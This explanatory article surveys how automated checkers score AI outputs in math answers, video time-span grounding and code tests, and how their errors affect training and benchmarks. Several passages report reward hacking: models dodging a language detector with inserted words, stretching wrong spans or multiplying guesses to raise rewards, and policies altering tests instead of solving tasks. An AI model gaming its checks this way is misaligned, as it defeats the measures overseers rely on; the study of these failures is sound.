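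The cascade reached no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, mostly because it could not parse the expression. It accepted all the others. Xin counts the cases without a verdict separately from rejections, but a policy in training receives the same reward for both if the reward function gives 0 whenever the checker crashes.

Even two configurations of the same library can differ widely. Math-Verify's two modes disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. When the answer had a percent sign, the LaTeX mode accepted all 20 test cases and the plain mode accepted none. Xin doesn't count this as a defect, since a developer may reasonably decide either way, but a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing which configuration was used.

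Such choices can affect published rankings. In February 2025 Hugging Face, which ran a widely used leaderboard for open models, rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted because the mathematics scoring had been faulty (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The new checker was the library whose two modes came last in Xin's table, so a checker can improve on its predecessor and still reject many right answers.

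### Why the failures cluster

A checker tends to fail repeatedly on the forms its rules don't cover, and those forms depend on its method. The string normalizer doesn't calculate, so it can't match 2/4 to 1/2. It also rejected 35% of the rewritten square roots and 25% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals. Math-Verify's LaTeX mode does calculate, and it accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, but it rejected a correct fraction when a period or a line break followed it.

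Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX mode's failures and 74.1% of the plain mode's. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text, not difficult mathematics, and that most of it would be easy to fix. The fixes do seem easy, but the 93.0% partly reflects how the audit was built, because about half of the equivalent rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX mode rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but the audit included only 634 rewritten sets. Mathematical notation would cause a much larger share of the failures on an examination full of sets and intervals. Xin acknowledges that real responses don't contain the different kinds of rewrite in equal numbers.

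### Accepting 10,001 for 10,000

Checkers need some tolerance because models round. If the key is 600/7, an answer of 85.71 is off by about 0.005%, and most people would accept it. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, requires that

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

With a key of 10,000 and an answer of 10,001, the left side is 1/10,000, which is exactly 0.0001, so the checker accepts the wrong answer. With a key of 9,000, an error of one gives about 0.00011, and the checker rejects it. The permitted error grows with the key. With a key of 1,000,000, the checker accepts errors of up to 100 in either direction, so 200 wrong whole numbers pass.

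The audit found exactly this threshold in the cascade, which accepted all 206 off-by-one answers for keys of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 for smaller keys. Its average false positive rate of 16.0% therefore combines a rate of 100% for the larger keys with 0% for the smaller ones. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer. The flaw can't affect AIME answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but counting problems often have larger answers.

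A stricter tolerance would fix this case but reject correct answers in others. The checker in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has a default tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for ordinary numbers, under which 85.71 no longer matches 600/7. Even 10⁻⁴ can be too strict. One problem asks how long two workers need together if one takes 12 days alone and the other takes 14. The exact answer is 84/13 days, but the answer in the key is rounded to 6.46. The two differ by 0.024%, so a checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ rejects the exact answer. No single tolerance suits both counts and rounded decimals. A checker could require whole-number keys to match exactly and allow for rounding only when the key is a decimal.

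In training, a loose tolerance can stop progress early. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers with checkers that had a tolerance of 10% or 100%. By about step 50, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer the model gave. Nearly all responses then earned the same reward, and accuracy leveled off below that of a model trained with a correct checker. These tolerances are at least a thousand times looser than 10⁻⁴, so the off-by-one flaw would probably do much less damage.

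### How many rejected answers were right

Xin's rewrites show what a checker can get wrong, but not how often it makes these mistakes on real responses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 Big-Math problems four times. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker that allows for some differences in LaTeX. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models then compared each of these with the key, and Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of these rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

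The 38.5% is easy to mistake for the false negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. The abstract of *TinyV* even gives it as a share of all responses, but there were a million responses (four to each of 250,000 problems), and the wrongly rejected ones were at most 9% of them. If nearly all of the responses that Prime Verifier did not reject were right, its false negative rate was about 10%. This is close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for another rule-based checker, which accepted no wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems. Huang and colleagues, who compared rules with model judges, likewise found that rules rarely accept wrong mathematical answers but reject between 7% and 14% of the right ones.

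The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. For one problem, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Another problem asked whether a stopped clock or a slow one shows the correct time more often. Its key was a full sentence, and the model answered "stopped". The next most common cause was differences in formatting and notation, as when the key gave the interval (−∞, −5) and the model wrote k < −5. For problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

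Some of the answers that Xu and colleagues consider equivalent are debatable. For example, they count 1.3% as equivalent to a key of 1.27%, but a teacher might mark it wrong if the question asked for two decimal places. Whether to accept a rounded answer is a matter of marking policy, which the checker's designer may have to decide even for an objective question.

### Repairing the rejections

Running two large models on every rejected answer would be too slow and expensive during training. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, on 159,000 examples labeled by larger models. TinyV checks only the responses that the rule-based Prime Verifier has rejected, and it can reverse those rejections. This means it can correct false negatives but not false positives, and it adds a false positive whenever it reverses a rejection by mistake.

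To test the effect on training, they took two base models and trained each once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. The table shows the percentage of problems solved afterwards:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
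| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The average rose by 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, but without HardVerify-Math it rose by only 0.2 and 1.6. Xu and colleagues assembled this benchmark from 250 problems on which Prime Verifier had rejected a right answer. A language model graded the answers, so the gain on it probably reflects better solutions and not just more convenient notation. Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks, which may have favored the models trained on its rules alone.

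The training questions also favored TinyV. Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 difficult problems that had already produced false negatives, so TinyV had more to correct than it would in an ordinary collection. The experiment shows that false negatives can hinder a policy's training, but the effect is probably smaller in typical training.

The second checker, TinyV, added only 6% to the time per training step. That figure excludes the one-time work of creating TinyV, for which larger models labeled 638,000 examples. A version that wrote out an analysis before each verdict gave similar results but lengthened training from 18.7 to 53.7 hours.

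### What a false negative teaches

The update treats a rejected right answer like a wrong one. Suppose the policy writes half of its right answers to a question as 1/2, which the checker accepts, and half as 0.5, which it rejects. The update makes the policy more likely to write 1/2, but it also makes the reasoning behind the rejected answers less likely, even if that reasoning was just as good.

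If the rules reject every right answer to a question because it is written as 0.5, the policy learns nothing from that question. Early in the TinyV experiments, Prime Verifier found no right answer among the eight responses to about 50% of the questions, while the larger models found none for 35%. In the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no reward. These tend to be hard questions that the policy has only begun to solve, where a reward would be most useful.

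False negatives like these may be harmless, because a model can learn the form a strict checker requires, as exam candidates do. One of Egashira and colleagues' experiments gives good evidence for this. The checker rejected correct answers that contained a common LaTeX command for displaying a formula. The model stopped using the command, and its accuracy eventually reached about the same level as with a correct checker, though it took longer.

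Plesner and colleagues also found that training can tolerate many scoring errors. They trained a model to write short programs and, 20% of the time, inverted the test results for all its answers to a question. The final score was within one point of the score without errors, though the uncertainty allowed for a loss of almost three. However, these errors were random and went in both directions, whereas a rule that wrongly rejects a form of answer does so every time.

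The comparison with a strict examiner fails when the policy can't find a form the checker accepts. Exam candidates know the examiner's requirements, but the policy has to discover them by occasionally writing an answer that earns a reward. It is unlikely to produce "Any odd number of participants" word for word. Xin's cascade returned no verdict on any rewritten set, so it might give no reward for such answers however the policy wrote them. As Egashira and colleagues point out, a policy gets no useful signal from a subject in which the checker rejects every answer.

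Even when the policy finds a form the checker accepts, users may not want it. In a deliberately extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every response in English. The Qwen model learned to solve the problems in Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both models recovered most of their accuracy, but neither wrote answers that an English-speaking user would expect.

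Developers can avoid many false negatives by training only on problems with simple numerical answers, but then the model gets less practice with other kinds of problems. Xu and colleagues trained the same two base models on 5,000 such numerical problems from the DeepScaleR collection. These models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained with the same rules on harder-to-check problems. The comparison may favor the latter models, because half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which also supplied their training problems.

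A strict checker is a bigger problem in evaluation than in training. A model in training can learn the notation the checker accepts, but a finished model can't, so it may rank below a weaker model that happens to use that notation.

### When the key is wrong

As with multiple-choice questions, the answer key can be wrong. While looking for false negatives, Xu and colleagues' two larger models also identified three Big-Math problems with wrong keys. This is weak evidence of how common such errors are, because the models were asked to compare answers with the keys, not to solve the problems again.

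Some answer keys are incomplete rather than wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the keys with a model's answers that had been marked wrong. On inspection, 16.4% of these answers were correct. They had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

The harm from a wrong answer key depends on how often the policy produces the same wrong answer. Suppose the policy solves a problem correctly seven times out of eight and once makes the mistake in the key. Only the mistaken answer earns a reward, so the update favors the mistake. If none of the eight answers matches the key, the problem has no effect on the update. A misprint in the key therefore usually makes the problem useless for training, while a common mistake in the key can train the policy to make it.

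In the experiment with replaced keys, accuracy fell further as the share of replacements grew. When the researchers replaced every key, the model scored 9 points lower on the set of 500 MATH problems. About a sixth of the replacements were right, so keys that were all wrong might have done more harm. Egashira and colleagues report that performance collapsed completely when the same researchers used random answers as keys.

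Better normalization can't correct a wrong answer key, and neither can a second checker that uses the same key. Xin's audit wouldn't detect the error either, because it treats every key as correct. Somebody has to solve the problem again. Problems on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key are a sensible place to start.

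## A time span in a video, scored by overlap

In temporal grounding, a model receives a video and a description such as "a person walks into the living room" and replies with the event's start and end in seconds. The checker computes how well this span overlaps a stored one. Because the answer is just two numbers, the checker has little trouble with unfamiliar forms of a right answer, which are the main difficulty in checking mathematics. The overlap calculation is exact, but the stored span is much less certain because people often disagree about when an event starts and ends.

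### Computing the overlap

The usual score, which Video-FLAIR also uses, is temporal IoU (intersection over union), the overlap of the two spans divided by their union. Suppose the reference runs from 12 to 20 seconds and the model answers 14 to 24. The spans share the 6 seconds from 14 to 20 and together cover the 12 seconds from 12 to 24, so the IoU is 6/12 = 0.5.

A model can't raise its score by answering with a very long or very short span. An answer of 0 to 60 contains the whole event but scores only 8/60, or 0.13. A span inside the event scores its length divided by the event's length, so it scores below 0.5 if it is less than half as long as the event.

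The same timing error lowers the score more when the event is short. An answer that starts and ends two seconds late scores 0.33 if the event lasts four seconds and 0.90 if it lasts forty.

Benchmarks summarize these scores as mean IoU, the average over all questions, or as recall at a threshold, the share of questions on which the model's top answer has an IoU above the threshold. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 is written R1@0.5, and the usual thresholds are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If three answers score 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9, the mean IoU is 0.55, R1@0.5 is 67% and R1@0.7 is 33%. If the middle score rose to 0.69, the mean would rise to 0.60 but both recall figures would stay the same.

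### Where an action ends

*What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta, 2017) tested how far people agree on when an action starts and ends. Paid online workers marked the start and end of actions that earlier annotators had marked. The average IoU between the new and old spans was 0.725 for Charades, which contains short videos of everyday activities at home, and 0.587 for MultiTHUMOS, which contains sports videos. Almost a quarter of the new Charades spans had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the old ones. People found the end of an action harder to place than the start, with median errors of 1.4 and 0.9 seconds respectively.

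Alwassel, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors*, did the same for ActivityNet, a large collection of longer videos. They gathered three new spans for every action and measured agreement as the median IoU over all pairs of the four available spans, which came to 0.641. The workers already knew which action to mark and roughly where it was, so they disagreed only about its boundaries. In an informal test, the researchers asked colleagues which frame showed the end of a long jump, and 67% picked the same one.

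Both teams still thought the benchmarks were usable. Sigurdsson and colleagues left out the uncertain stretches around each boundary, so that only the middle third of an action and the time well outside it counted. Agreement between people rose to 0.798. The models' scores rose by about one point each, and their ranking stayed the same. Alwassel and colleagues concluded that disagreement between annotators was not a major obstacle to progress. These conclusions date from a time when models often failed to recognize the action at all. Disagreement about boundaries matters more once models usually find the right event and differ by a second or two.

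### Stricter definitions

Much of the disagreement is about what a description covers. *Trespassing the Boundaries* (Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues, 2017) examined three datasets of videos from body-worn cameras. For the action "pour", one dataset marked little more than the pouring itself, while another included picking up the container and putting it down. Labels varied even within a dataset. One segment labelled "cut pepper" lasted 3 seconds and showed a single slice, and another lasted 80 seconds and showed someone picking up the knife and slicing the whole pepper.

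They therefore proposed a rule for where an action begins and ends, which they called the Rubicon Boundaries after a psychological model of how people carry out intentions. The span begins with the last preparatory movement that leads directly to the goal and ends when the person achieves the goal. For "open fridge", it begins when the hand reaches for the handle, not when the person walks up to the fridge, and ends when the door is open.

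In a small test, five people marked actions in a video knowing only the name of each action, and a different group marked the same actions using the rule. The average IoU between two annotators was 0.63 without the rule and 0.83 with it, and the standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.11. The rule helped much less when Moltisanti and colleagues gave it to online workers, only a quarter of whom correctly answered two questions about what it meant. Three trained annotators then used the rule to relabel a whole dataset of 1,141 segments. A program that recognized the action in each segment was right 65.6% of the time with the new spans, up from 61.2% with the old ones. The rule doesn't determine whether slicing a tomato is one action or many, so annotators need a separate convention for that.

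Agreement was higher still in *AskStream* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a model watches a video as it arrives and has to ask the user for missing information before it answers. The benchmark stores the time windows in which asking and answering are appropriate. When two annotators independently re-marked the windows for 160 items, their average IoU was 0.962 for asking and 0.971 for answering, and their boundaries differed by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

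The annotation protocol probably explains most of this. It ties the boundaries to evidence. For example, a window for answering might open when the relevant object comes into view and close when it disappears. The windows are also long, about half a minute on average, which makes a high IoU easier to reach. But even on a five-second event, differences of 0.2 seconds at each end would give an IoU of about 0.92. People can therefore agree closely about time spans when the protocol defines the boundaries by what is visible, but most benchmarks provide only a short description.

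### Errors and habits in one benchmark

Charades-STA, a widely used benchmark for temporal grounding, takes its videos from Charades. *TimeLens* (2025) reports a manual audit of Charades-STA and two other benchmarks. The annotators saw each video and its descriptions but not the stored spans. They looked for five kinds of error:

- the event happens more than once
- the event doesn't happen
- several descriptions of one video refer to the same event
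- the description is unclear
- the stored span is inaccurate

The annotator who found an error also corrected it by rewriting the description or choosing another event, then marked the span. A second annotator checked the result, and a batch with too many errors went back for relabeling.

In Charades-STA, 34.9% of the samples had inaccurate spans, which lower the score of a correct answer, and 20.6% had duplicate descriptions, which only count the same event twice.

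The corrections changed the ranking of models. On the original labels, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored well below several open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the corrected Charades-STA, Gemini-2.5-Pro had a mean IoU of 0.528 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.393. The reversal shows that the ranking depends on the labels. It doesn't prove that the new labels are right, since the new annotators have their own habits, but their written criteria and the second check are good reasons to trust the new labels more.

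*Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence about such habits. It compares the spans stored in Charades-STA with those that five annotators marked for 1,000 of the dataset's descriptions in a 2020 study by Mayu Otani and colleagues. The annotators' spans had a median length of 4.2 seconds, against 7.1 seconds for the stored ones. Charades-STA reuses the spans from the original Charades action labels, which include a few seconds before and after the action.

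Xu and colleagues widened each annotator's span by 2 seconds on both sides. They then counted how often it reached an IoU of 0.5 with the benchmark's span, and how often it did so with the median span of the other four annotators:

| Annotator's span | Reaches 0.5 with the benchmark | Reaches 0.5 with the other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| As marked | 44.0% | 67.2% |
| Widened by 2 seconds on each side | 73.7% | 51.6% |

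Widening the spans brought them closer to the benchmark but further from the spans other people had marked. A model can therefore score higher on Charades-STA by adding a margin that most viewers would consider wrong.

In one clip, for example, a woman in a red hooded sweatshirt walks into a bathroom carrying a mug. The benchmark's span is 0.4 to 9.2 seconds, and one annotator's is 1.4 to 5.8. The system that Xu and colleagues built predicted 2.6 to 4.6:

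| Span | IoU with the benchmark | IoU with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2.6–4.6 s | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Prediction widened by 2 seconds on each side, 0.6–6.6 s | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Annotator, 1.4–5.8 s | 0.50 | 1 |

Here the margin also improved the prediction by the annotator's standard, because the predicted span was too short. Across the benchmark, the share of descriptions for which the system found the right video and reached an IoU of 0.5 rose from 11.75% to 21.37%. Only the width of the spans changed, and Xu and colleagues chose the margin using just 20 labeled examples. The same margin lowered the score of a competing model that was trained on the benchmark's labels and had presumably learned to predict longer spans.

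On ActivityNet Captions, the margin raised the annotators' agreement with the benchmark only from 35.1% to 37.6%. The stored spans there have a median length of 28.2 seconds, so a few more seconds hardly change the overlap. Agreement was low with or without the margin, so a fixed margin can't explain every difference between the annotators and the stored labels.

### Overlap as a training reward

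IoU gives a nearly correct time span a high score, even when its digits differ from the reference. The usual way of training a model on examples teaches it to reproduce the stored text, so it can penalize such an answer heavily. *Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference span from 2 to 4 seconds. An answer of 1.9 to 3.9 seconds would be heavily penalized in training on the text, although its IoU is 0.90.

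Partial credit also makes more questions useful for reinforcement learning. If four answers have IoUs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and the update makes the better spans more likely. An exact-match rule would score all four answers 0, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

The overlap score is only as reliable as the stored span. Suppose one annotator marks an event from 12 to 20 seconds and another from 12 to 18. If the policy answers once with each span, the answer that matches the stored label scores 1 and the other scores 0.75. Storing the other annotator's label would reverse the two scores, and the update would push the policy in the opposite direction.

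IoU gives a score of 0 to every span that misses the event, whether the span ends one second before the event starts or is off by ten minutes. If every answer in the group misses, all the advantages are zero. This is a particular problem in long videos, where a short event is easy to miss.

Wang and colleagues dealt with it mainly by choosing suitable training examples. They tested the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 339,000 examples and selected about 2,500 of moderate difficulty. They trained for five passes over this set, and after each pass they dropped the examples on which the model now scored above 0.7.

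They also changed the reward, because they thought that plain IoU was too generous to some answers. Their timestamp-aware IoU multiplies the ordinary IoU by a penalty for each boundary:

timestamp-aware IoU = IoU × (1 − start error / video length) × (1 − end error / video length)

In their example, the event fills a whole 30-second video and the model answers 10 to 25 seconds. The IoU is 15/30 = 0.5. The start is off by 10 seconds and the end by 5, so the new score is 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.83 = 0.28. In a five-minute video, the same event and answer would score about 0.48, because the penalties shrink as the video gets longer. The variant therefore changes scores little in long videos. It also doesn't help with complete misses, because their IoU is zero and the new score is too.

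The benefit of the variant is uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested it on TVGBench, their own benchmark of 800 questions. The table shows R1@0.7 for training with and without it:

| Training | Plain IoU | Timestamp-aware IoU |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, unselected examples | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| One pass, examples of moderate difficulty | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| Several passes, unselected examples | 14.2% | 16.4% |

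The largest gain, 2.2 points, corresponds to about 18 questions, and in the same comparison R1@0.3 fell slightly, from 39.9% to 39.4%.

The complete method, Time-R1, performed well for its time. It reached an R1@0.7 of 16.4% on TVGBench, against 12.8% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. On Charades-STA, it scored 35.3% without training on that benchmark and 50.1% after further training on it. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 46.2%, from a small model built specifically for temporal grounding. On ActivityNet, Time-R1 scored 34.0%, behind a specialized model at 37.6%.

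Wang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the same small amount of data. Reinforcement learning raised the mean IoU on ActivityNet from 0.163 to 0.292. Ordinary training raised it to 0.259 when it adjusted only a small set of added weights, but lowered it to 0.154 when it adjusted the whole language model. *TimeLens* points out that this comparison is unfair because reinforcement learning takes much longer on the same data. But in its own test with equal training time, reinforcement learning still scored higher on all three corrected benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.05 in mean IoU.

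In that test, the model answered without writing out any reasoning first. A version that reasoned first took almost twice as long to train and did worse on two of the three benchmarks. *TimeLens* also found that performance peaked when the IoU reward stopped rising, and that further training made the model worse.

### Repairs to the reward

Later work has tried to give the policy some signal when it misses the event. *TAR* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a "soft" IoU, which can be negative. When two spans don't overlap, the score is minus the gap between them divided by the time from the earlier start to the later end. If the event runs from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds and the model answers 15.4 to 18, the gap is 3.2 seconds and the total time is 14.6, so the score is about −0.22. An answer closer to the event would score higher, so a group of answers that all miss the event can now produce an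 update.

The formula has a flaw, because the policy can raise its reward by extending a wrong span away from the event. If the model answers 15.4 to 30 instead, the gap stays the same but the stretch grows to 26.6 seconds, and the score improves to −0.12. This works only while the span misses the event, because extra length lowers the score as usual once the spans overlap.

Guo and colleagues also reward intermediate guesses that the model makes while it reasons, with more weight on later guesses. They recognized that a model could then earn more simply by guessing more often. This form of reward hacking isn't possible when only the IoU of the final answer is scored. If every guess had an IoU of 0.6, three guesses would earn 3.6 and ten would earn 33. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the number of guesses and a target number. If the target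 were three, ten guesses would lose 245 points.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *VideoTemp-o3*. Their model can select part of a long video, look at it more closely and then answer a question about it. They warn that a model may select segments arbitrarily if plain IoU is part of the reward, because a lucky overlap is rewarded and a miss isn't penalized. They therefore subtract 0.1 whenever the IoU is below 0.1.

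They compared three versions of the reward. On ReXTime, a benchmark that tests both spans and answers, the mean IoU was 0.262 with no IoU reward, 0.238 with plain IoU and 0.295 with the penalty. On VideoMMMU, which tests what a model learns from educational videos, the scores were 51.6%, 44.2% and 53.2%. Plain IoU did worse than no IoU reward on four of their five measures, so a reward can be correct for each answer and still harm training. The penalty doesn't help when every span in a group misses, however, because subtracting the same amount from all the rewards leaves the advantages at zero.

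Liu and colleagues also had people check and correct the spans used for reinforcement learning. If several parts of a video could answer a question, the annotators marked all of them whenever possible, so that a correct alternative would not count as a miss in the reward.

Another weakness of IoU is that it can give the same score to spans that cover different parts of an event. *Beyond Scalar IoU* (Cho, Jhoo and Kim, 2026) gives more weight to the parts that few answers in the group cover. Suppose that an event lasts 10 seconds, seven of eight answers cover exactly the first half, and one covers exactly the second half. All eight have an IoU of 0.5, so there is no update. With the new weights, the seven similar answers score 0.39 and the other one scores 0.61. Its advantage is +2.65, so the policy becomes more likely to cover the second half. An answer still earns no credit for time outside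 the stored span.

With the same base model, this method reached an R1@0.7 of 37.6% on Charades-STA, compared with 35.3% for Time-R1, and 26.2% on ActivityNet, compared with 21.4%. It also did better than plain IoU when Cho and colleagues trained both under identical settings. But its weights redistribute credit within the stored span, so they can't correct a span that is too long.

### What the policy learns from the labels

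Rising scores on Charades-STA may mean that a model is better at finding events, or that it has learned how the benchmark's annotators draw boundaries. The annotators in Otani's study reached an IoU of 0.7 with the stored spans only 18.0% of the time, according to Xu and colleagues. Time-R1 did so 50.1% of the time after training on the benchmark, but it probably doesn't understand the videos that much better than people do. When Xu and colleagues widened the human spans by 2 seconds on each side, the human figure rose to 51.6%, almost the same as Time-R1's.

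The results of a second model, VideoChat-R1, make the same problem visible. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VideoChat-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 18,000 examples, including 5,338 from the training part of Charades-STA, with plain IoU as the reward for time spans. Three teams have measured its mean IoU and that of the base model:

| Labels | Tested by | Base model | VideoChat-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
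| Original Charades-STA | Li and colleagues | 0.290 | 0.608 |
| Original Charades-STA | Liu and colleagues | 0.385 | 0.549 |
| Corrected Charades-STA | *TimeLens* | 0.393 | 0.337 |

Training produced a large gain on the original labels and a loss on the corrected ones. The size of the contrast is uncertain because the teams used different settings and the correction also changed some of the descriptions. Still, much of the gain probably came from the policy learning the benchmark's conventions for marking spans, even though the checker computed every overlap correctly.

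Training on overlap can also teach a model to find events. VideoChat-R1 improved from 0.211 to 0.366 on the original ActivityNet labels, which were not part of its training. Time-R1 scored slightly below the base model on the corrected Charades-STA, but on the corrected QVHighlights, a benchmark of video blogs and news, it scored 0.492 against the base model's 0.316. *TimeLens* trained the same base model on relabeled data, again with IoU as the reward, and changed how the model receives the time of each frame. The model's mean IoU rose on all three corrected benchmarks, including from 0.393 to 0.488 on Charades-STA.

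Li and colleagues also trained a model to write video captions, which they could not score by overlap because two good captions may share few words and mention events in a different order. Instead, they used a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge. It breaks the reference caption and the new caption into lists of events and checks which reference events follow from the new caption. The reward is the share of reference events that do.

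This reward measures only how much of the reference a caption covers, so it does not penalize invented events. A policy could exploit that by writing long captions full of plausible guesses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward was "not entirely rigorous", but the exploit did not show up in their results. On a separate captioning benchmark, the share of reference events that the captions covered rose from 27.9% to 33.1%, and the share of described events that were correct rose from 33.8% to 45.4%.

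## Programs and proofs, checked by running them

Two correct programs may have little text in common, but a computer can run each one and check what it does. A test of a sorting function, for example, gives it a list of numbers and checks that they come out in order, whatever method the function uses. Such a test can score an open answer without a model judge or a reference solution.

The same is true of formal proofs and of some mathematical constructions. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 competition problems that ask for both a proof and an object, such as a coloring or a tiling. A program written for each problem checks whether the model's object meets the conditions. A known solution is used only to test the checker.

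### How tests score a program

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, applies such tests to repairs of real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass on it and must still pass afterward, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The model doesn't see the tests, and the patch counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

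A wrong program can pass every test. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. The program starts with 0 as the largest number so far, goes through the list, and replaces that number whenever it finds a larger one. The first three rows below are the test suite:

| List | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −4, −7 (not tested) | −4 | 0 |

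The program fails whenever all the numbers are negative, but it earns the same reward as a correct one. A fourth test with only negative numbers would catch the mistake, but whoever wrote the tests would have to think of that case.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The developers' fix changed two functions that must stay consistent, but their tests check only the first. An altered fix that leaves them inconsistent still passes every test.

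### Why tests and matching rules err in opposite directions

Rules that match answers, as in mathematics, mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program that passes every test can still contain a mistake that whoever wrote the tests didn't foresee.

Adding tests reduces the false positives. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that more tests can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. But some of the newly rejected patches may be correct, because a test can require something that isn't in the task description. In one SWE-bench task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description doesn't include. A patch that solves the problem but uses another name fails, just as a correct answer in different words fails an exact-match rule.

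HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks from 2021, provided early evidence that weak tests can miss many errors. A project called EvalPlus added test inputs, some written by a model and others made by altering existing inputs, and used reference solutions to get the expected results. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extended suite had 80 times as many tests and lowered pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had. Some of HumanEval's original reference solutions were also wrong.

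The extended tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

Weak tests don't always harm training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the original MBPP tests inflated the training reward but barely affected accuracy on new problems. The policy apparently did not learn to produce the mistakes that the tests missed. The risk is greater when a policy can alter the tests, and in some experiments policies learned to do this instead of solving the tasks.

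### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI announced it would no longer report results on the benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026), now marked as archived, lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% as of September 1.

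OpenAI based its decision partly on an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation.
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The audit deliberately covered tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. But a model that scores 97% on the original 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82.

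Memory probably explains some of these passes. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The tests can't detect such recall because they check only what a patch does.

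Other audits looked for wrong patches that had passed. Wu and colleagues describe one that covered 877 such patches from three systems. The researchers ran all the developers' available tests, not only those the benchmark uses, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also ran each patch and the developers' own fix on newly generated inputs, and the results differed suspiciously for 260 patches. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A bug report often doesn't specify what should happen with an unusual input, so even experts may be unable to tell whether a difference is an error.

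Developers also disagree about patches in simpler settings. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%). None of the developers maintained the software, so they lacked a maintainer's knowledge of what it was supposed to do.

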